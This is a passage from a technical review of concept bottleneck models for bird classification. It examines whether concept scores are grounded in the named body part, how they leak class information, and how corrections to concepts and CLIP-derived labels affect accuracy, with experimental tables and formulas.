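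Because voted labels never vary within a species, training rewards whichever patch best separates species with black wings from species without them. A patch with an eye, the base of a beak and the edge of a cap can identify a goldfinch better than a patch of black feathers, which many other birds also have. The vector for "black wing" can therefore come to match the heads of black-winged species. Brendel and Bethge saw a similar shortcut on ImageNet, where a BagNet often recognised a fish called the tench from the fingers holding it, because many photos show anglers posing with their catch.

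The 0.80 for head concepts is less impressive than it looks, because a model that looked at the head for every concept would also score well on them. A stricter test takes pairs of concepts that share a description but name different parts, such as a yellow crown and a yellow belly, and checks whether each concept's patch lies closer to the part it names than to the other one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model trained on voted labels scored 0.519, and the one trained on per-image labels scored 0.569.

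Per-image labels weaken the shortcut because a worker who didn't see the wing usually leaves its colour unmarked, so the head predicts the label less well. Some of the shortcut remains because birds of one species still share most of their attributes. Tails and legs still scored close to zero. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this is because these parts are small and outlying and the grid is coarse. The grid can't explain much, because neighbouring patches are only 8 pixels apart and the test allows an error of 34 pixels.

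The per-image model was also less accurate, with a concept accuracy of 74.8%, but its AUC of 70.2% was higher than those of the standard CBM (64.0%) and the CEM (66.6%) trained on the same labels. Part of this advantage may come from cropping the photographs around the bird, which the researchers did not do for the CBM and the CEM.

Furby and colleagues trained CBMs on playing cards without a small-patch constraint. The labels were accurate and the cards appeared in many combinations, and most concepts drew on the right card. The bird model had small patches, but its labels never varied within a species, and it used the wrong part. In these two cases, the labels mattered more than the architecture.

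### Blurring the evidence

Saralajew and colleagues also ran their blur test on the patch-based model trained on voted labels. Its scores are cosines, so they range from −1 to 1.

| What they blurred | Average fall in the concept score |
|---|---|
| the named part | 0.437 |
| a random place | 0.082 |
| an unrelated part | 0.284 |

The last two values follow from the reported differences of 0.355 and 0.153. Unlike the CEM's scores, these clearly respond to the image, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the part. When the named part was on the head, blurring it lowered the score by 0.755 and changed the predicted species in 49.4% of cases. When it was elsewhere on the bird, the score fell by only 0.135 and the predicted species changed in 13.9% of cases. That drop in score is smaller than the average effect of blurring an unrelated part, possibly because the unrelated part was often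 on the head.

The blur may exaggerate the gap, because it removes the fine edges of the eye and beak but leaves a black wing black. The low value for other parts could therefore mean that the model does look at the wing but only needs its colour. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the PCK results also point to the head and don't involve blurring. A more direct test would be to blur only the head and measure how far the wing scores fall.

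### Patch size and network depth

Both network depth and receptive field can affect whether a concept's score draws on the wrong part. On the synthetic shapes of Raman and colleagues, locality leakage rose with depth even when the receptive field stayed the same. The BagNets keep nearly the same layers as a ResNet-50 and change the receptive field, so their results don't conflict with that finding.

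They also measured different outcomes. Locality leakage includes the response to noise that never occurs in a photograph, while the probe measures how much information the scores carry about the species in ordinary photographs. Using neighbouring shapes could not help a network, however large its receptive field, whereas using neighbouring parts of a bird can help it a lot.

A patch-based model could even do badly on locality leakage. Suppose the patch over a grey throat has a cosine of −0.3 with the "white throat" vector. If noise on the background creates a patch with a cosine of 0.9, the score becomes 0.9, because it is the maximum over all patches. The noise can't push the score below −0.3, because the unchanged throat patch still counts towards the maximum. Small patches therefore guarantee that a score comes from one small place, but that place can be anywhere in the photograph.

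### Limits of the sweep

The researchers tried joint training only with 33-pixel patches. They used the highest cosine and fixed vector lengths in every variant, so they did not test the effect of average pooling or varying lengths. The probe still reached 72% on the ResNet50 scores without either of them, so neither is necessary for species information to enter the scores. Both could also add to the problem in a standard CBM.

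Replacing the backbone also changes more than the patch size. A BagNet shrinks the image less, so the model takes its maximum over a finer grid, which gives a concept vector more chances to match a patch in the wrong place. Small patches also make the network a weaker recogniser in general; its ImageNet accuracy, for example, drops when patches shrink from 33 to 17 pixels. A useful control would be a network with a large receptive field that is equally weak on ImageNet. If its probe accuracy also fell to about 43%, the loss would be due more to weaker features than to the restriction to local evidence. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that the sweep is not an exact causal breakdown of where CBM accuracy comes from.

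## Whether the class prediction uses the concept scores

A "white throat" score that comes from the throat still explains little about the species prediction if that prediction depends mostly on other information. The scores can encode information beyond the concepts they are named after, or the label predictor can receive information that the scores don't contain. Researchers call both leakage.

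### A species in the second decimal

Suppose a model scores "grey wing" at 0.71 for every California gull and at 0.74 for every herring gull. A user will take both scores to mean that the wing is probably grey, but a linear label predictor with large weights can use the small gap between them to tell the species apart. For example, suppose the herring gull's class score minus the California gull's is 100 × (wing score) − 72.5. This difference is −1.5 at 0.71 and +1.5 at 0.74, so the model classifies every bird correctly. Its explanation for a herring gull would be "herring gull, because the wing is grey", although both species have grey wings. Rounding the wing scores to 0 or 1 removes the gap, because both become 1.

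Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that information also leaks in sequential training, where the class loss cannot push scores apart as it can in joint training. A soft score expresses the concept predictor's confidence, which can be slightly higher for one species' wings even if the predictor never saw a species label. The label predictor trains on those scores and can exploit the pattern. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) therefore links leakage to soft scores under both training schemes.

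Mahinpei and colleagues tested three remedies: training the concept predictor without the class labels, adding unnamed dimensions to hold whatever else the task needs, and concept whitening, which aligns each axis of a layer's features with one concept. None fully solved the problem. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) described a trade-off in which a label predictor trained on concept probabilities predicts classes better, but the concept predictions get worse and interventions work less well. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Havasi and colleagues' solution is to keep the concept scores hard, put the extra information in a side channel, and predict the concepts one after another so that each prediction can take account of the earlier ones.

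### Two measures of leakage

In 2025, researchers introduced two measures based on mutual information. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the average number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$, and the entropy $H(y)$ is the number of bits needed to identify the class. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use formulas equivalent to

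$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\ I(y;\hat{c}_i) - I(y;c_i)\big)}{H(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ I(\hat{c}_j;\hat{c}_i) - I(c_j;c_i)\big)}{\sqrt{H(\hat{c}_i)\,H(\hat{c}_j)}}.$$

Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ carries about the class, compared with the true concept $c_i$. Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other.

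If the two gulls are equally common, identifying the species takes one bit. Every wing is grey, so the true concept gives no information about the species and $I(y;c_i) = 0$. The score determines the species, so $I(y;\hat{c}_i) = 1$ and the CTL is 1. After rounding, every score is 1 and the CTL is 0.

The subtraction can hide leakage. A score that is often wrong about its concept loses some information about the class, but it can gain the same amount from an unrelated cue, which leaves the CTL at 0.

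In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) computed both measures on generated images of fictional robots. The robots come in two types, which differ in features of their body parts, such as the shape of the head or feet. The researchers wrote the rule that links parts to types, so they know the true value of every concept. They report one training run per model.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
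|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The CEM leaks about twice as much as the standard CBM on both measures, CTL and ICL. The ECBM, which links image, concepts and label through an energy network, leaks almost nothing. But until someone intervenes, it predicts the label directly from the image, without using its concept scores. So CTL and ICL measure what the scores contain, not whether the class prediction uses them.

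Moreau and colleagues jointly trained a model on news articles with photographs and found that concepts with high leakage of one kind (CTL) tended to have high leakage of the other (ICL). Poorly detected concepts leaked more about the class than well-detected ones. They then added a squared version of CTL to the training loss, which penalises a concept score for carrying more or less information about the class than the true concept does. The "true" concept values came from similarity scores computed by other models, so the loss can only push the model's scores to carry as much class information as those values do.

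### Leakage without poor grounding, and the reverse

Neither formula includes a region of the image, so leakage and poor grounding can occur separately. Four hypothetical predictors for "grey wing", trained on voted labels, illustrate the combinations of leakage and grounding.

| What sets the score | Grounded | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| whether the wing is grey, as 0 or 1 | yes | no |
| the exact shade of the wing, as 0.71 or 0.74 | yes | yes |
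| the species' label for "grey wing", after recognising the bird by its head | no | no |
| the same label, with the species encoded in the second decimal | no | yes |

The third predictor is the lookup table that does well on voted labels. Its scores equal the labels exactly, so its CTL and ICL are both 0, although it never uses the wing. A leakage score of zero is therefore not evidence of grounding. The second predictor uses only the wing, but its scores contain more information than the concept's name implies. To check that a "grey wing" score depends on the wing and conveys only whether it is grey, a researcher needs to test both grounding and leakage.

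### What the concept scores can support

To test whether a model's predictions depend on its concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM and a CEM on CUB and froze them. They fitted linear probes on each model's soft scores and on the same scores after rounding. For the CEM, they also fitted a probe on the concept vectors that its label predictor receives. The table gives species accuracy in percent.

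| Model | Training labels | Model itself | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | species labels | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| CBM | species labels | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| CEM | per-image labels | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| CBM | per-image labels | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |

Saralajew and colleagues call the difference between the model's accuracy and that of the probe on soft scores the bypass gap. For the CEM, the gap is 7.2 points with species labels and 15.3 with per-image labels. For the CBM, it is 3.6 and 1.0 points, respectively.

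The two models' gaps are not directly comparable, because the CBM's label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores. Some of the gap may come from this difference. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the CBM's gap as a sign that its class predictions depend partly on other pathways. That interpretation is hard to accept, because the label predictor of a standard CBM receives only the concept scores. The gap more likely comes from a difference in fitting or in the form of the scores. For example, if the label predictor used logits and the probe used probabilities, the probe would lose most of the differences among scores close to 1.

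The CEM does have another path, since its label predictor receives a vector for each concept. The probe on these vectors comes close to the model's own accuracy or slightly exceeds it, so the probing method doesn't explain the other probes' lower accuracy. Comparing the two CEM probes avoids the difference in training. The probe on the vectors is 5.3 points more accurate than the probe on the soft scores with species labels, and 16.3 points more accurate with per-image labels. A user who reads only the scores can't see the extra information in the vectors.

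The results with rounded scores are also relevant to the remedy that works for the gulls. With species labels, rounding lowers the probes' accuracy by less than one point. The decimals contain very little of the species information, because each species' voted list already sets it apart. With per-image labels, rounding lowers accuracy by 13.5 points for the CEM and 5.1 for the CBM. Some of that loss may be legitimate, because rounding also removes the difference between a doubtful concept and a certain one.

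A model may not use all the information that a probe can recover from its vectors. Skirzyński and colleagues trained CEMs on robots with six types of feet and tested them on robots with those types and four new ones. The concept list had an entry for each of the six types but none for the general shape, pointy or flat, which matters for the label. A probe fitted on the vectors of robots with the new feet recovered the shape at least 99% of the time in every run, so the vectors contained it. But a probe fitted on the training robots was right on the new feet only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the CEM's label predictor made little use of the shape.

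### Interventions as a test

An intervention tests more directly whether the class prediction uses a concept score, because it changes the score and shows whether the prediction changes too. But correcting a "curved beak" score can mislead the label predictor when that score tracks the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues described this risk but did not test any interventions.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Species A and B are equally common, and seven in ten birds of species A have a curved beak, compared with three in ten of species B. A photograph shows a species A bird with a straight beak. The model scores its yellow legs correctly, which adds 2 to the log-odds of species A (the natural logarithm of the odds of A against B).

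If the beak score $s$ comes from the beak, a curved beak multiplies the odds of A by 7/3 and a straight one divides them by the same factor. The label predictor learns

$$\text{log-odds of A} = 2 + 1.69\,s - 0.85.$$

Now suppose the score comes from the plumage instead. It is 1 for 98% of species A and 0 for 98% of species B, whatever their beaks look like. A label predictor that trains on these scores learns that they are nearly conclusive:

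$$\text{log-odds of A} = 2 + 7.78\,s - 3.89.$$

| Beak score comes from | Value of $s$ | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| the beak | 0 | 1.15 | 76% |
| the plumage | 1 | 5.89 | 99.7% |
| the plumage, after a person enters 0 | 0 | −1.89 | 13% |

The person correctly changes the beak score to 0, but this makes a correct class prediction wrong. The label predictor weights the 0 as it learned to for plumage, which is much more heavily than a straight beak warrants.

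Independent training would avoid this if the concept labels described each photograph, because the label predictor would then learn the smaller weight from the birds' actual beak shapes. It wouldn't help with voted labels, because the vote would label every species A beak as curved and every species B beak as straight, and the label predictor would again learn to treat the beak as conclusive. Shin and colleagues' white-bellied black terns are a real example, since entering their true colour can make the model predict the wrong species.

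To separate the effect of a correct value from the effect of intervening at all, Skirzyński and colleagues first replaced concept scores with the model's own answers, rounded to 0 or 1, and then repeated the interventions with the true values. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots where they intervened. The complete concept set contains every concept in the labelling rule, while the incomplete one lacks the unseen foot types.

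| Model | Concept set | Own answers, rounded | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | complete | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| CEM | complete | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| ProbCBM | complete | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| Standard CBM | incomplete | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| CEM | incomplete | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | incomplete | −17.7 | −6.7 |

Rounding the concept scores changed nothing for the standard CBM, which suggests that its label predictor depended only on whether each concept was present. For the CEM, an intervention that left every concept answer the same lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points. The vector mixture it replaced must have held useful information beyond the answer, although this could include legitimate uncertainty as well as leaked information. Setting the concepts to their true values more than made up for the loss.

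Entering true concept values improved the ProbCBM's accuracy only a little, or even lowered it. Skirzyński and colleagues trace this to concepts that the model can't recognise in the image, such as whether a robot has knees. The model's "present" and "absent" vectors for such a concept are nearly identical, so entering the true value gives the label predictor almost no information and discards what the image-based vector contained.

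The same researchers also tried interventions on the first 25 species of CUB, using the workers' per-image labels for all 312 attributes. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on these labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. The same correction lowered the accuracy of a label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%. This was a single training run, and the researchers didn't try the model's own rounded answers on the birds. The fall could therefore come from leakage, or from a mismatch between what the label-free scores measure and what the workers marked.

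### The defence of leakage

Removing leakage can reduce accuracy. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete, meaning that the image contains information about the class that the concepts lack ($I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$, where $X$ is the image, $C$ the concepts and $Y$ the class). A model that uses only the concepts can't be accurate in that case. Saralajew and colleagues share this view and consider CUB incomplete because the workers' answers give little information about the species. With the voted labels, however, the 112 concepts identify every species, so whether CUB is incomplete depends on which labels are used.

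Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. He splits each concept's representation into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that an intervention overwrites and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Write $R$ for all the remainders together, $\hat{C}$ for the full representations, and $-i$ for every concept except $i$:

- Sufficiency: $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. The remainders hold all the class information that the concepts lack.
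- Localization: $I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$. What concept $i$ adds about the class sits in the part that an intervention overwrites.

Localization here means a place in the representation, not in the image, so a "grey wing" score that comes from the bird's head could still count as localized.

Sufficiency is the easier condition to train for. Under standard assumptions, it amounts to minimising the class loss after an intervention on every concept:

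$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the representation of image $x$ after the true concept values $c$ have replaced the predicted ones. Localization is hard to optimise directly. Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesis is that it follows anyway, because gradient descent favours simple solutions, and using a true value that the training supplies is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

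He tested this on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. One model was a hybrid CBM, whose label predictor receives the 22 concept scores and 500 extra numbers not supervised by concept labels. Trained with a strong weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$, it reached 73.3% species accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without the extra numbers. Their concept AUCs were similar, at 93.7% and 93.9%, and interventions also helped the hybrid model. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$, large hybrid models barely responded to interventions.

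Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the label predictors by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. The hybrid model and the independent CBM shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two independent CBMs from different random starts (4.5). He takes this as a strong sign that the hybrid model uses concepts much as the independent one does. But 500 small weights can together affect the prediction more than five large ones, and a small weight on an input with large values can have a large effect. The hybrid model's lead of 26 points must come mostly from the extra numbers, which its explanations leave out.

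In another experiment, he trained an ordinary network with $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$, writing the true concept values into 22 chosen neurons, but used no loss that made those neurons predict the concepts. Interventions then improved the network's accuracy. Each neuron's own output also came to track its concept to some extent, with an average AUC of 80.8%, well below the hybrid model's 93.7%. An intervention that improves accuracy therefore shows that the label predictor responds sensibly to a value a person supplies, but not that the model's own score for the concept is accurate or grounded.

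*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that leakage about the class can be useful if researchers control it, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

### Harm from partial corrections

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$ trains only for the case where a user corrects every concept, which will rarely happen. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some concepts are corrected. The paper, co-authored by Espinosa Zarlenga, revises his earlier claim.

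They prove that localization can hold exactly, and sufficiency as closely as one likes, while correcting the concepts still makes the predictions worse. In their construction, a concept prediction is wrong with probability $p$, and sufficiency falls short by the binary entropy of $p$, which is about 0.08 bits for an error rate of 1%. Correcting the concepts can still add an arbitrarily large error. This depends on using squared error with unbounded values, since species accuracy can only fall to zero.

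The trouble comes from correcting the concept scores while the extra numbers stay fixed. If the extra numbers cancel out the concept predictor's usual mistakes, correcting a mistake leaves the cancellation in place, and the label predictor receives a combination of scores and extra numbers that did not occur in training.

On CUB, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts and trained hybrid CBMs on each. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and tracked the average class loss. Without any intervention loss in training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the class loss by 0.0198 on average. With the intervention loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$, it lowered the class loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its uncorrected value at some point. Corrections did more harm when the concept set left out more of the species information.

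Their remedy penalises each single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the class loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Training samples $S$ and $i$ at random. Adding this loss to $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$ cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

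The percentages overstate the problem, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises above its starting point at any step, however slightly. The largest rise along an order averaged 0.0054 with $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$ alone and 0.0004 with both losses. The losses are averaged over many photographs, so they don't show how often a correction changes a right answer to a wrong one for a single bird, which is what a user would notice.

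Both losses train the label predictor to respond well to true concept values, and neither depends on which part of the image a predicted score comes from. A "curved beak" score that comes from the plumage could therefore pass both tests and mislead a user about the beak if they read it before correcting anything.

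## When a vision-language model supplies the part concepts

Most image collections lack attribute labels like CUB's, and paying people to make them is expensive. Label-free CBMs therefore take their concepts from a language model and their labels from a vision-language model, trained on paired images and text. This avoids the species-wide vote and the workers' mistakes, but the labels' accuracy then depends on how well the vision-language model can tell a white throat from a white bird.

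### From a species name to a concept score

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a handwritten list of twelve bird body parts. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, which colours, patterns and shapes each part can have, and combined the answers into phrases such as "barred white tail". They then asked it to pick the phrases that fit each species and dropped those that fit none.

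CLIP scores the phrases. It consists of an image network $E_I$ and a text network $E_T$, which turn a photograph $x$ and a phrase $t$ into vectors of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,t) = \frac{E_I(x)\cdot E_T(t)}{\lVert E_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(t)\rVert}.$$

Researchers have turned such scores into a concept bottleneck in several ways:

- LaBo passes the CLIP scores directly to the label predictor.
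- The label-free CBM adds a concept layer to an image network and trains it to produce scores that resemble CLIP's. It then trains the label predictor on that layer's output.
- VLG-CBM, which Srivastava (2024) introduced, replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts free-text descriptions. If the detector finds a "red tail" in a photograph, the label for that concept is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
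- A post-hoc CBM in the narrow sense takes pictures with and without a concept from a separate dataset and finds the direction in a trained network's feature space that separates them. If the network is CLIP's own, the text vector of the phrase can serve as the direction.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-hoc" for every model that adds a concept layer to a frozen network, including the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM.

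### Phrases about a single part

The concept "barred red tail" applies to a bird only if its tail is both barred and red. CLIP learned to give a whole image and its caption similar vectors, and a caption such as "a red bird on a branch" can match its photograph even if the vectors don't record which part is red. The supplement to *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for CLIP's weakness at locating parts.

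Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared CLIP's scores on CUB with the labels for all 312 attributes. Concept accuracy was 24.4%, yet a linear classifier that received only these scores named the species correctly in 75.8% of photographs. The 24.4% may be the overlap between the $k$ concepts labelled present and the $k$ highest-scoring ones, which is how *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines concept accuracy; that paper uses the same group's model as a baseline. The figure is probably not the share of correct yes-or-no answers, because always answering "absent" would score far higher.

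Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts. For one orange and black bird, the highest-scoring concepts included an orange upper tail, throat, breast and forehead. "Orange throat" scored 0.283 and "black throat" 0.256, although a plain throat can't be both. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace part of this problem to the usual training loss, which treats each concept separately, even when concepts exclude each other. Their model compares concepts with one another during training and learns a separate visual query for each, so each concept can draw on different image features.

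Vision-language models make a related error on the repainted birds of the SUB benchmark. EML Munich's project page describes a test in which the colour with the highest CLIP-style score in each group, such as all crown colours, counted as present. The models found the new colour more often than chance, but did worse than chance at recognising that the old colour was gone.

CLIP has trouble even with the name of a part alone. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compares photographs of the same class with and without a visible part, such as the tail. On CUB, the average CLIP score (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 15.58 with the part and 15.61 without it, and the photographs without the part scored higher in half of the comparisons. Photographs of a different class that lacks the concept averaged 12.73, so the score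 mostly reflected the class. The researchers note that photographs with a missing part are more often close-ups, which can raise the score. This may hide some real ability to detect parts, but a concept bottleneck would receive the same misleading scores.

### Why species accuracy doesn't reveal the errors

A model can classify well from concept scores that have no meaning for a user. Suppose a network's features vary in only two ways, $u$ and $v$. Two scores equal to $u+v$ and $u-v$ have no such meaning, but together they determine $u$ and $v$, so the bottleneck doesn't limit the information available to the label predictor.

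Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version. Let the feature vector $a$ of every image lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace with orthonormal basis $U$. Take $K \ge m$ random directions, the rows of a matrix $P$, and compute the scores $c = \sigma(Pa)$ with an invertible function $\sigma$. Then

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c),$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, the matrix that undoes the multiplication by $PU$. A label predictor can apply the network's original classifier to this reconstruction and match its accuracy exactly. Because the reconstruction is a matrix multiplication, a linear label predictor suffices if it receives $\sigma^{-1}(c)$, the scores before the squashing function.

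Real features satisfy the assumption only approximately, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, random directions classified images about as well as the same number of meaningful concepts from several published methods. This explains how CLIP scores with 24.4% concept accuracy can support 75.8% species accuracy.

Srivastava proposed a partial safeguard, the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), which limits how many concepts a prediction may rest on. High accuracy is harder to reach with random scores at an NEC of 5, because five numbers can't rebuild the whole feature vector. But NEC doesn't restrict what the concepts mean, so five scores that each respond to a bird's head, whatever part they name, could still give high accuracy.

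### Shifted pictures and patterned mistakes

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concept layer itself on synthetic images of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, for which they knew every true concept. They trained a label predictor on each model's concept scores, and also applied to those scores the correct rule for mapping true concepts to the 36 classes. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the correct rule should work too.

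| What the concept layer learned from | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained label predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true labels, same kind of image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| true labels, very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| true labels, a quarter flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP's labels | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| labels from DINOv3, another vision-language model | 58 | 100 | 78 |
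| Grounding DINO's labels (VLG-CBM) | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained label predictors reached 99% or more in every row, which hid failures that the correct rule exposed. VLG-CBM's 4% is close to the 3% expected from guessing. Its concept accuracy of 85% could come largely from answering "absent", since Grounding DINO rarely detected these concepts. The researchers blame the plain geometric shapes, which look nothing like the detector's training photographs, so the 4% is weak evidence of how well the detector labels birds.

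Training on different images causes the failure in the second row. A model that learned "striped" from abstract patterns may not recognise stripes on a wing, even though the word means the same thing. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of learning across datasets:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda.$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the average absolute error of the concept scores on the images of interest, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the same error on the separate dataset. The term $\Omega$ allows for limited data, and $\lambda$ is the error of the best single predictor for both datasets, which is assumed to be negligible. The estimated difference between the datasets is $\hat{d} = 2(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell their images apart.

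If the classifier only guesses, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the estimated difference $\hat{d}$ is 0. If it never errs, $\hat{d}$ is 2 and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error for scores between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for very different datasets, but $\hat{d}$ can still rank datasets. On the synthetic images, $\hat{d}$ had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors, and computing it requires no concept labels for the images of interest.

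The models that learn from CLIP or a detector use the right images with unreliable labels. Write $\tilde{c}(x)$ for the label the vision-language model supplies, $c^*(x)$ for the true one, and $f(x)$ for the image features. For a standard concept layer, the training result is also the best fit to the true labels only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0,$$

which means that the label errors have no connection with anything the features record. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a vision-language model that marks "boat" whenever it detects water. The image features record water as well, so the concept layer learns to score water as a boat, and more photographs only confirm the mistake.

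CLIP's tendency to assign a bird's main colour to its parts is an error of this type. If CLIP scores "orange throat" too high for every mostly orange bird, the concept layer can reproduce the error by detecting that the bird is mostly orange. The bird's overall colour can then serve as a shortcut to a part's colour, as the species did with the voted labels.

Random errors do much less harm, as the third row of the table shows, but they don't meet the condition exactly. If researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, a present concept is labeled 1 only three quarters of the time, so the best-fitting scores are 0.75 for present concepts and 0.25 for absent ones. These values are wrong, but they are on the correct side of 0.5, so the yes-or-no answers are still correct.

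The researchers propose measuring both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the features. They prefer Grounding DINO because its average correlation was lowest, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. The correct rule in the table gives the opposite ranking, with DINOv3 best and Grounding DINO worst. The correlations also differ very little, so the measure seems more useful for detecting patterned errors than for choosing between labelling models.

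Their definition of a faithful concept layer also doesn't depend on which image region the layer uses. It requires the lowest possible error against the true concept values, so a layer that correctly infers the colour of a bird's hidden throat from its crown is faithful in this sense, although it fails a test of grounding.

### One prototype per phrase

Jeon and colleagues tried to make label-free scores come from the right place. Their Locality-aware CBM (LCBM) starts from the standard design, which averages a 7 × 7 grid of features. During training, they add a second branch that indicates where each concept should be:

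1. They cut the photograph into 49 overlapping crops, one for each grid cell, and CLIP scores every crop against every phrase. For CUB, a crop is 56 pixels wide, and each cell keeps the seven phrases that fit its crop best.
2. Every phrase has one prototype, which the model compares with the features in each cell. In each cell, the model blends the seven candidates' prototypes, giving more weight to those that resemble the cell's features.
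3. The model averages the blends over all cells and predicts the species from the result. This extra task teaches the prototypes to match recurring parts of birds.
4. For each concept, the model computes how much every cell contributed to the score, much as Grad-CAM does. A penalty then pushes this contribution map towards the prototype's similarity map, in which only the three strongest prototypes per cell count.

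The penalty for concept $k$ is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(V_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(M_k)\big)$, where $V_k$ is the contribution map, $M_k$ is the prototype's map, and softmax turns each map into shares that sum to 1. Adding the same amount to every cell of $V_k$ raises the concept's score but leaves the shares unchanged. So the penalty trains the model on where the evidence for "black beak" should be, but not on whether the beak is black. Training uses no concept labels either, so only the species loss determines the score's overall level.

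Using CLIP on crops reduces the problem of matching part concepts to a whole image, but the crops can't be too small. When Jeon and colleagues reduced the crop size to 32 pixels, the model's highlighted areas covered an average of 44% of the named part's box, down from 51%. They suggest that CLIP can't tell which part such a small crop shows.

### Four tests of where label-free scores come from

To test the model, the researchers marked the position of each part in 300 photographs per dataset with a point and a box. GPT-4o determined which concepts were present. For each of these, they drew a Grad-CAM map and counted everything above half of its maximum as the highlighted area. They then computed four measures:

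- Inclusion is the share of concepts whose highlighted area contains the part's point.
- mIoU is the average overlap between the highlighted area and the part's box, divided by the total area the two cover together.
- REP is the share of the box that the highlighted area covers.
- Deletion sets the pixels in the box to zero and measures how much of the concept score remains, after a sigmoid.

The table gives the results on CUB in percent. Precision is the share of a prediction's ten highest-contributing concepts that GPT-4o found in the photograph.

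| | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.2 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| Precision | 44.7 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Inclusion | 65.3 | 53.8 | 72.4 |
| mIoU | 28.3 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| REP | 37.6 | 30.6 | 51.2 |
| Score kept after deletion | 87.2 | 90.4 | 79.3 |

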